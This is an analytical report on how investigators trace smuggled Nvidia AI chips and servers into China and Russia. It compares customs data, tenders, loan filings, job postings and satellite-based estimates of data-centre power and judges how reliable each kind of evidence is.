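A customs declaration may give the date, exporter, importer, product code, quantity, weight, value and a short description of the goods. For AI chips, the description matters most because it sometimes names the model. The open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) searched such records and found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. In 2024, for example, a Vietnamese company with apparent links to a Chinese electronics firm sent 8 A100s and then 16 more to ELB International in Hong Kong.

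C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, did the most extensive public search of this kind, and also searched Chinese procurement records. It identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS dates the shipments to 2023–2025, while Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* dates the data to 2022–2025.

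Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New and ELB International, dominated the import side. All Eyes on Wagner had already named ELB, but this is weaker corroboration than it seems because both groups may have bought the same customs records. An error in those records would then appear in both investigations.

Some of the high-value records lack a weight or a freight cost, and some declare round values. A real sale of several dozen chips rarely comes to an exact round number of dollars, and without a weight, analysts can't check whether the crate could have held what the form describes. These are reasons to distrust the paperwork, but they aren't strong evidence of smuggling, because careless traders also round numbers and leave fields blank, and data vendors can lose entries when they compile records.

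Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. That day appears to be part of the $13.4 million total. If so, it makes up nearly two-thirds of the total, and the remaining shipments over several years come to less than $5 million. Tom's Hardware suggests that the company was trading ahead of the tighter US controls of April 2025. That is doubtful for the A100 and H100, because the US had restricted them since 2022 and the April change concerned the H20. It seems more likely that the company was rushing to trade before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, which would have made it harder to supply the transit countries.

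The $13.4 million also includes chips from the AD102 family, which Nvidia uses in gaming and workstation cards. Even if all of it had been spent on data-centre chips at $25,000 each, it would have bought only about 540.

C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", and court cases support this. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say a fake property company sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. That one case involves nearly as many chips as C4ADS's whole search may have found. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is about 190 times the C4ADS total. These are allegations, and the Super Micro co-founder whom prosecutors charged has pleaded not guilty. But even if only a tenth of the $2.5 billion is right, the shipment records captured very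 little of the trade.

C4ADS could count only records that name a restricted chip, and smugglers rarely write a name such as "H100" on the form. The lawful first leg of a chip's journey is much easier to see. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. That is about $34,000 for each of the company's 136,000 known GPUs, a plausible price for chips bought inside servers. Trade data are therefore good evidence of what entered Southeast Asia but very poor evidence of what left.

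C4ADS says only that Megaspeed imported the $4.6 billion of hardware and that its owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware confuses these imports with onward shipment when it describes the hardware as "migrating to China".

### Russia: the disappearing exports

Russia offers a better test of these methods because the sanctions are broader and trade changed abruptly. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia's central bank stopped publishing detailed trade data. *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), which the Brussels think tank Bruegel has updated since, reconstructs the missing figures from the records of 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade. Because the mirror method is replacing Russia's records here, its results can't be checked against them.

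However, commercial vendors continued to obtain individual Russian customs records. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compares these records with other countries' reports to the United Nations for "Tier 1" goods, the integrated circuits that the US and its allies consider most important for Russian weapons. Reported exports to Russia fell sharply after the invasion. Yet Russian customs recorded imports of almost $300 million in December 2022 and around $200 million a month in mid-2023, compared with $50 million to $150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021.

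Innocent causes such as freight costs and late arrivals might move a figure by several per cent, but they can't easily explain this mirror gap, in which one side's total collapsed while the other's rose. Most of the recorded imports came from Hong Kong and China, which suggests that Western chips were arriving through traders there.

Re: Russia (2023) summarises a press investigation that found the same route using records from the Indian vendor Export Genius. In 2022, Russia received 2,358 large shipments of chips from leading US makers, worth more than $740 million, of which $570 million came from Hong Kong and mainland China. Rustavi 2, a Georgian broadcaster, relayed a Bloomberg figure of $1.7 billion in chip imports over nine months, apparently of 2023. That is about $190 million a month, close to the $200 million above. The match suggests the arithmetic is right but adds little further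 evidence, since all of these figures come from Russian customs.

The trading companies change constantly, so a search for a blacklisted company's name would show that its shipments had stopped even if the trade had moved to another company. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024), which announced sanctions on a group of Hong Kong suppliers, notes that the founders of one, Align Trading, registered it a week before the US blacklisted its sister company, Allparts. The two had sent Russia more than $27 million of Tier 1 goods. The sanctions also covered Turkish suppliers, including one that had falsified the end use of equipment at least once.

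Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods that clear customs in any of them can go on to Russia without another customs check. Analysts therefore look for European exports to these countries that rise far beyond what their economies could absorb. Such a rise is strong evidence of rerouting when it occurs in several small neighbours of Russia at once, but it gives only a rough estimate of the amount, because some of the goods stay. Bruegel's dataset includes Turkey and Kazakhstan but not Kyrgyzstan, Armenia or Georgia, so it misses part of this trade. Appliance shipments along these routes also led to the story that Russia was stripping household goods for chips.

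KSE (2026), the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics, found that the controls had considerably reduced Russia's imports of critical goods, with China the main remaining route. Chips are only one part of those goods. A rise in the dollar value of chip imports may also partly reflect higher prices. If middlemen double the price, the same $200 million buys half as many chips.

Most of these chips are cheap components for missiles, drones and machinery. They are very important to the war but add very little to Russia's AI compute.

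### The servers from India

The largest documented case of AI hardware reaching Russia comes from a Bloomberg investigation that The Edge Malaysia (2024) republished on 28 October. Using records from two trade-data firms, Bloomberg found that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. They were worth $300 million, an average of about $260,000 each. Specifications for 998 of them listed Nvidia H100 chips, which at eight per server is about 8,000 H100s.

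Bloomberg also traced the servers' route. Documents for at least 834 of them listed Malaysia as the country of origin, and Indian import records showed 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia between March and August. A Dell subsidiary in India had ordered those servers from a Dell subsidiary in Singapore. Dell said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and acts against partners who break export rules.

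The case shows how easily a mirror comparison can go wrong. If Russian statistics listed the 834 servers by country of origin, they would show more than $200 million of servers from Malaysia. Malaysia's statistics would show no matching exports to Russia, because it had sent the servers to India. The whole gap would arise because the servers were made in one country and shipped to Russia from another.

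Shreya's export records were probably so complete because the exports were legal in India, which has not joined the Western sanctions. The company had little reason to disguise the servers. Smugglers who fear prosecution leave far fewer records, so the Indian case is a poor guide to how much trade data would reveal about secret shipments to China.

On 30 October, two days after the report, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2024), sanctioned Shreya. Two days is too short to build a case, so OFAC must have been investigating already. It confirmed that Shreya had sent Russia advanced AI servers, as Bloomberg had reported, but described hundreds of shipments since 2023 worth "tens of millions of dollars" in total. Bloomberg had found at least three times that amount in five months. OFAC may have counted only the shipments it could prove.

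OFAC sanctioned 18 other Indian companies the same day, according to *OFAC Casts Wide Net with Sanctions Against Russia-Linked Indian Targets* (Dalling, Bhabha and colleagues, 2024). Shreya was still on the US list at the end of 2025, although OFAC lets it continue trading in medicines.

### After investigators use the data

Publishing a finding also warns the people whose trade it exposes. In *Covering their trail*, The Insider, an investigative outlet that covers Russia, found that Russian customs data for 2025 contain no shipments in 180 categories of high-tech goods that appeared in earlier data. It noted that the importers were still in business and concluded that the authorities were hiding the trade to protect suppliers from sanctions.

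Official figures showed Russian processor imports falling steeply in 2024, yet the manufacturer Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors, about 30% more than the year before, according to Notebookcheck. Executives explained that importers often declare processors under broader categories, and one told the newspaper Kommersant that delivery sheets often omit the word "processor", TechSpot reported. Both articles rely on Kommersant, so they count as one source.

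A fall in recorded Russian imports since 2024 is almost no evidence that the controls are working, because it could result from either a drop in trade or customs officers no longer recording it. Records from before the investigations became widely known are more reliable.

### The final user

Bloomberg's shipment records can confirm that AI servers left India for two named Russian companies. They also suggest that the servers came to India from Malaysia, although matching model names is weaker evidence than matching serial numbers. Even a complete shipment record ends with the importer, so it can't show who runs the servers now.

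Main Chain, one of the two buyers, describes itself as an importer and wholesaler of computer equipment. Its director previously headed a tourism agency and a tour operator, both of which had closed. A company like this almost certainly bought the servers for someone else, possibly a bank, a cloud provider or the Russian military.

The Insider found the same pattern in its study of Russian data centres. Server parts reached Russia through shell companies with no website or telephone number, and the paperwork listed mid-sized resellers as the buyers. The final customers, often much larger companies, did not appear on the customs forms.

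## Procurement records, company filings and loan documents

The buyer's own documents can provide evidence that customs records don't, because someone has to approve the project, choose a supplier, pay the invoice and often borrow the money. Buyers have little reason to hide the chip's model name, since the trade in restricted chips is legal inside China. The main risk is treating a document from an early stage of a purchase as proof that a later stage happened.

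### From plan to working machine

A large purchase normally passes through six stages, and each leaves its own records:

| Stage | Typical record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Investment approval, prospectus | A developer wants the chips |
| Tender | Invitation to bid | A buyer is looking for a seller |
| Award | Award notice, signed contract | A seller has promised to supply them |
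| Delivery | Invoice, acceptance record | A sale went through |
| Installation | Loan filing with an address and serial numbers | Borrower and lender agree that particular machines stand at a particular site |
| Operation | Opening announcement, company report, research paper | Someone is running the chips |

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese notices, plans, contracts and company disclosures and found projects built around restricted Nvidia chips worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) in total. According to NDTV's *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*, that total combines plans, signed contracts and finished sites. It also includes buildings and power systems, so dividing it by the price of a chip would not give a meaningful chip count.

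Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* shows how much a project's stage matters. Three proposed centres, in Fujian, Jilin and Inner Mongolia, account for about 10 billion yuan of the pipeline, and the largest of them was still looking for commercial partners. In Gansu, a consortium won a contract in July to build a centre meant to hold about 3,072 H100s and H200s, but Reuters could not establish that any had arrived. The city of Wuxi, by contrast, announced in March 2025 that a cluster of H800s had started operating.

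Even the Wuxi announcement leaves the legal question open, since Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023. The same question is open in a case involving Iran. Scientists at Chang Guang, the Chinese company that built a satellite now owned by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, wrote in a 2025 paper that they had trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800s. Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases* notes that nobody has established when the company bought them. It was legal to sell the A800 in China at times in 2022 and 2023, though never to a military user. The 2025 paper is excellent evidence that Chang Guang used the chips but provides little evidence of how it got them.

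Invoices are evidence of middling strength. Chinese tax records show that Sharetronic, a company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro and 32 Dell servers to its own Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, or about $300,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that the exact chips are unknown, but that all the possible chips were under US export controls at the time. A sale within a corporate group is weaker evidence of delivery than a sale by an outside supplier, because the money stays in the group.

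### Public tenders

Chinese universities, hospitals and state institutes publish many of their tenders and contracts. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the nonprofit C4ADS, counts at least 56 restricted US-designed chips in records from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The buyers were in at least six cities. They often listed the chips as one item in a large order, and often bought them through small regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

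C4ADS gives four examples of widely varying strength. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but had not yet awarded a contract. If C4ADS counted those twelve, the number of chips bought falls to 44. The order for a Peking University medical platform lists an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server, but no Nvidia GPU. Minzu University bought a facial recognition server, and C4ADS names no chip. Only the first example is an awarded purchase of a named AI chip. Since Nvidia sold A100s in China until 2022, that supplier could have been clearing old stock.

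Fifty-six chips in six and a half months is about 100 a year. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, thousands of times as much. The two figures are compatible because public tenders cover only public buyers. A private company such as ByteDance can buy servers under a contract that outsiders never see. C4ADS also counted only chips that the documents name, as it did in its customs search.

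Some sellers avoid mentioning American chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a study by the business-intelligence firm WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and found that American chips were frequently disguised inside "domestic" servers. A technical specification can sometimes reveal the chip. Live in the Future recounts a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, of tenders from late 2025 in which several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 has exactly that much, and no Chinese chip then in production did. A buyer who wanted a Huawei chip would be unlikely to specify that number, so the tenders are strong evidence that the universities wanted H200s, but they don't show that the universities got them.

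A search for purchases also misses rentals. The blacklisted Northwestern Polytechnical University paid a Chinese supplier 874,700 yuan ($123,000) for two H200s in October 2026, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*. In January it had awarded two contracts for seven months' access to servers with eight H200s apiece, each at about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of buying one chip.

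Press reviews of tenders go back to early 2024. The Japan Times' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite ban* (2024) reported Reuters' finding that dozens of Chinese entities had bought and received restricted Nvidia chips. A second Reuters review, published in Taipei Times (2024), found that ten entities had obtained servers containing such chips in the three months after the US tightened its rules in November 2023. SCMP's *Tech war* reported that Reuters could not determine whether the 11 little-known sellers had used stock from before the change. Nvidia said the tenders specified products that had been widely available earlier. In August 2024, C4ADS and The New York Times searched over 100,000 documents and identified 12 state-linked buyers.

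The old-stock explanation was reasonable at the time but is now much weaker. Nvidia began shipping the H200 only in 2024, after the tighter rules took effect, so resellers could not have lawfully stockpiled it beforehand. A Chinese tender for H200s fulfilled in 2025 is therefore evidence of diversion. One fulfilled in late 2026 is ambiguous again, because the US has since licensed some H200 exports.

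Military tenders also need careful reading. The New York Times found about 500 records in which Chinese military units tried to get Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems use at least 100,000 chips. That is a fair point about training the largest models, but one of the units wanted A100 servers to crack passwords, which takes far fewer. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a military laboratory that requested 16 H100s in May 2025. They acknowledge that they can't tell from procurement documents how much US hardware the military uses.

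### The data centres in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), local governments there had approved 39 data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2024, and about 70% of the computing power was to go into one compound in Xinjiang.

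More than a third of the headline figure was estimated rather than taken from the plans. *Chiny budują ogromne centra AI*, a Polish summary on benchmark.pl, explains that the figures given for 27 projects add up to about 72,000 chips. The plans for another 11 projects did not include a number of servers, and an estimate of what they would need added about 40,000 chips.

The documents also became less specific as projects advanced. Nyocor, an energy company, planned 250 H100 servers in its first phase, but its tenders didn't specify which chips the supplier would install. According to The Decoder, none of the project documents explained where the chips would come from. Local authorities offered free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, so developers had a reason to announce big projects whether or not they could get the chips.

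US officials thought at the time that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were in China. People familiar with the US investigations knew of no smuggling network that could deliver more than 100,000 to one place, and Bloomberg wrote, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, that it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 or could do so. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already estimated that smugglers brought in around 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

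The officials' figure of 25,000 was almost certainly far too low. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that by October 2026 US officials believed smugglers had moved at least 115,000 chips into China. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 alone is 159,000 H100 equivalents, about six times the officials' figure.

This still doesn't show that the chips reached the desert. By June 2025 at least seven of the projects were under construction or had secured tenders for computing services. Later that year the Chinese government told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper relaying Reuters, reported that one site in a north-western province had planned to use Nvidia chips but stopped before construction began.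 Reuters' sources didn't name the site, so it may not be one of the 39, and they weren't sure that the order applied nationwide. The Gansu contract, which specifies H100s and H200s, suggests that some developers went ahead despite the order.

The people who doubted the plans were wrong about how many chips smugglers could bring in, but they may have been right about the data centres.

### Loan documents from Shanghai

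The best documentary evidence so far comes from records that borrowers file. Chinese companies have to register details of their financing contracts in a database run by the central bank's credit agency (El Financiero, *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China*, 2026). When a company pledges servers as collateral, the entry may list the maker, the model, the location and sometimes the serial numbers. Serial numbers are valuable because the manufacturer assigns them and keeps its own records of them, which the borrower doesn't control.

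In November 2026 reporters searched these filings for companies linked to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed, the cloud company with some 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for. Many of the entries concern the Yangtze River Delta Project, a large data centre in Shanghai.

One company at the site, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall with 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Bloomberg looked up the serial number from the filing in a public warranty database, which listed the Taiwanese company Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a model name that matches this type of rack. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Gigabyte declined to say when or to whom it had sold the rack. It is also unclear how the rack reached China, though almost any route would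 have been unlawful for Blackwell chips.

A second set of filings allows a stronger check because some of the servers could be traced by serial number. In January 2025, Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng pledged 193 servers in Shanghai, worth 485 million yuan ($73 million). They included 22 Dell servers with H800 chips and 52 Super Micro servers with H100s or H200s. Bloomberg gave the Dell serial numbers to a person familiar with the original sale, who confirmed that the buyer was Aperia, a Singapore cloud company and official Nvidia partner. Business Today reported that Dell told Bloomberg it had stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

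The records therefore trace the Dell servers from the maker to a buyer in Singapore and on to a borrower in Shanghai, with only the last leg missing. The date of that leg matters legally, because moving an H800 to China before the October 2023 restrictions may have broken no rule, and the filing shows only that the servers were there by January 2025.

The New York Times applied the same method more widely and matched nearly 400 servers to manufacturers' records, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. For most of the H100 and H200 servers, Gigabyte's warranties began between March 2024 and August 2025. These dates make it unlikely that the servers were stock from before the controls, an explanation that the 2024 tenders left open. The newspaper also found that Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, a listed company, had bought 28 Blackwell servers from a Chinese supplier for nearly $15 million.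 How the supplier got them is unknown.

The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports that Reuters found up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million in the same registry, but that the records don't establish whether the equipment held prohibited chips or how it entered China. One entry allows a rough check. It lists 1,024 GPUs with a combined speed of 989 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second), or about 966 teraflops per chip. If that refers to 16-bit operations, the usual convention in China, each chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 966 × 16, or roughly 15,500, close to that of an H100 or H200. The chips were therefore very probably from Nvidia's Hopper generation, but the figure can't show whether they were H100s, H200s or H800s, because all three have the same raw speed.

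Only one shipment suggests a possible route. Shanghai Kezhan, a company that described a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the site, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The Business Times reports that the customs form called the goods "storage chassis", but their product code was for complete servers. The unit price was $264,108, far too high for a storage chassis and very close to the average price of the H100 servers that went from India to Russia. At that price, the shipment would contain about 42 machines. These could include the 32 H200 servers, but Kezhan's filings gave no serial numbers to check.

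Adding Bloomberg's 193 servers, Reuters' 764 and The New York Times' 400 together would count some machines twice, because Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng's appear in both the Bloomberg and New York Times figures. Reuters also warned that its figures don't necessarily represent separate purchases. The true number could also be much higher, because the registry covers only hardware that someone pledged or leased, and the reporters were looking at one network of companies.

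### Could a borrower invent the collateral?

A borrower has a motive to exaggerate its collateral, since more collateral supports a bigger loan. The GB300 filing is the easiest to doubt because it depends on a single serial number, which could come from a photograph or a dealer's paperwork. Labels can also be moved from one machine to another. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used a hair dryer to remove stickers from real servers and put them on dummies. The warranty database shows that Gigabyte made such a rack, but not where it is.

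The loan is also oddly large for its collateral. It was $14 million against 72 chips, or about $194,000 per chip. That is nearly three times the price of the 28 Blackwell servers that Jiangsu Lettall bought, which cost about $67,000 per chip if each server held eight. The bank may have had other security or accepted an inflated value. In either case, a loan amount is not a reliable measure of how much hardware secures it.

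However, the filing came from the bank, which stands to lose money if the rack doesn't exist and so had good reason to inspect it. The 22 Dell servers are much less likely to have been made up. A fraudster would have needed 22 genuine serial numbers, and would have had no reason to choose ones that all came from sales to a single Singapore company that Dell later dropped over diversion concerns.

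A borrower could more plausibly pledge real servers but misstate their location. A group with data centres in both Malaysia and Shanghai could list Malaysian machines at the Shanghai address, and every serial number would still match the manufacturer's records. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an inspection by someone other than the borrower could rule it out.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements also reveal something about companies' hardware. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) read advertisements from six Chinese AI companies for the Epoch AI study *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. They call this a "smoking gun" for the company's use of Nvidia chips in inference.

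The posting is good evidence of that, but almost no evidence of hidden compute. ByteDance would need the same engineer whether its chips were lawful H20s, smuggled H100s or rented machines in Malaysia, so the likelihood ratio for smuggling is close to 1. Wu and colleagues also note that the postings give no quantities and that they found nothing in them about foreign cloud computing. Other ByteDance postings favoured applicants who knew Huawei's and Cambricon's chips, which shows interest in domestic hardware but not how much of it the company uses.

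A job advertisement is more useful when it names a restricted chip model and an address. Shanghai Shuoyao, the company that later pledged the GB300 rack, advertised for engineers to work with H100s and H200s at an address half a kilometre from the Shanghai data centre. The advertisement could have been innocent, because Shuoyao provides services to Megaspeed and the engineers might have been looking after servers abroad. The loan filings have since listed H200 servers at the site itself.

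## Satellite imagery and electrical power

Satellite images let outsiders examine a data centre without relying on its operator's paperwork. The servers are indoors, but they turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre needs rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof to remove it. Analysts count and measure that equipment to estimate how much power the servers can use, and then how many chips that power could run.

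### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, backup generators in a row beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings, but to count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

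The first calculation gives the IT power, the most electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, using patterns it found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A data center needs more cooling than its computing hardware alone requires because the system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

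One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 15 MW per fan. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

The second calculation turns IT power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

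The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the equipment around it. Epoch AI derived it from the specifications of an Nvidia Blackwell rack and applies it to other companies' servers. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so with this factor each H100 needs about 1.2 kilowatts (kW). A building with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 82,000 of them. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's H100e value gives the building's compute.

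Errors can enter at every step:

| Step | What can go wrong | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the cooling equipment | Analysts mistake one type for another | Can make the result useless |
| Estimate the heat it removes | Fan speed and operating conditions vary | Up to 2× either way on paper, usually much less |
| Convert heat to IT power | The real overhead differs from the assumed one | With the previous step, within 1.4× for 80% of estimates |
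| Convert IT power to compute | The chip model is wrong, or some racks are empty | About 2.5× between Huawei's and Nvidia's recent chips |

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause large errors in power estimates. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat. The resulting estimate was 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

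The factor of two comes from the cooling products' specifications, and TechSpot reported that the main unknown is fan speed. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. That range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, and errors at new sites could be larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so another group might count the cooling equipment on the same roof differently.

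American sites are easier to check because local governments publish permits. Epoch AI had six sources on total power for OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Fewer documents of this kind are usually available for sites in China, so estimates there depend more on satellite images.

### Huawei's campus in Horinger

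Huawei announced its data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, so the site is not hidden, but it is a useful example because the main steps of the power estimate are public. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a condensed Epoch AI report, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images of the campus's three zones. All three contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. They estimated 286 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment on the remaining four buildings.

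Three of the four buildings appear to be running. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears with coloured "ghosts". Epoch AI found these on all three buildings. One image also seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. The fourth building had shown no signs of operation, though a local government announcement indicated that it was complete in September 2026. Epoch AI expects it to start in late December.

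These signs show that cooling equipment is on, but a hall of empty racks could look the same from above. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), its database page for the site, therefore multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area. That lowers the 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which the three running buildings account for 170 MW. If Huawei's own buildings are fuller or emptier than the rest of the district, the true figure would be proportionally higher or lower. The estimate also depends heavily on Building 5's roof, because that building accounts for 83 of the 170 MW.

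Cottier and Bye estimate from the 170 MW that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs are in operation. This is 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs supply nearly all of the 81,000 H100e total.

The 90% interval for that total runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold range. When it launched the database, Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That may be true of power, at least at well-documented American sites, but it is too optimistic for compute at a site like Horinger.

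Epoch AI also compared its result with the site's electrical equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. An analyst who misread the cooling towers wouldn't make the same mistake about the substation, so the comparison makes a large error like the one in Wisconsin unlikely.

The 304 MW and 286 MW figures agree less closely than they appear to, however, because a substation has to power the cooling as well as the servers. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre's peak power is 1.4 times its IT power, or 1.2 times for the largest cloud companies. If the 304 MW is the substation's total output, it could support about 217 MW of IT equipment at the higher ratio. That is less than 286 MW but very close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI gives for all four buildings after allowing for empty racks. This match may be partly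 coincidence, since Huawei could be more efficient than the ratio implies. The generators would support only about 164 MW, but operators sometimes install fewer than they need for full load.

Neither check tests the number of chips. Cottier and Bye couldn't see the chips, so they inferred which chip models the company would have installed from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. Those sales estimates are also uncertain. SemiAnalysis separately estimated that Huawei produced 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs.

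Cottier and Bye consider their result plausible because it would take only 11% of the 910Cs available, out of 907,000 sold by the end of March 2026. The share would be about 21% if Huawei had sold 500,000 and about 5% if it had sold 2 million, and either would be plausible for one of the company's main sites. Horinger therefore provides almost no evidence about how many chips Huawei has sold, and citing the 105,000 figure to confirm the sales estimates would count the same information twice.

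### Chip type, owner and use

Buildings that look identical from above can hold very different amounts of compute, depending on their chips. Epoch AI puts the Abilene data centre, which uses Blackwell chips, at 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 0.8 kW per H100e. At Horinger the figure is about 2.1 kW. If Horinger's three running buildings were full of Blackwells rather than Ascends, the same 170 MW would support about 210,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

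Huawei's own documents indicate that its main campus uses Huawei servers, and nobody has suggested that the site is filled with smuggled Nvidia chips. The chip model is much less certain at sites that belong to landlords. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another large campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e. It describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance" and assumes that they are 910Cs because of what was available at the time. With Blackwells, the same power would support about 270,000 H100e. The difference of about 150,000 H100e is nearly a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling into China, and it depends on the chip model, which satellite imagery cannot show.

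Imagery doesn't establish what the chips are doing, either, because training a model, answering users' questions and ranking videos all produce heat. Cottier and Bye inferred Horinger's purpose partly from Huawei documents about the servers, which are mainly for training and running large models.

Estimates of China's total data-centre capacity are far too uncertain to show whether it is using diverted chips. With accurate totals, analysts would not need to identify the chips at each site. If China's working AI data centres needed far more chips than Chinese companies had made and foreign ones had lawfully sold, the excess would point to diverted hardware. But Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) write in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count of more than 1,000 facilities comes to over 24 GW, which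 includes ordinary data centres as well as those for AI.

The 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's central estimate would need about 0.5 GW if they were Blackwells and 0.8 GW if they were H100s. That is 2–3% of the 24 GW, so a 5% error in the count of buildings would exceed the estimated power demand of all the smuggled chips.

### Thermal and night-time images

Thermal cameras measure surface temperature, so they can help show whether a data centre is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones for this and to identify the type of cooling. A drone can distinguish a warm unit from a cold one next to it, but a foreign research group can't realistically fly a drone over a campus in Inner Mongolia.

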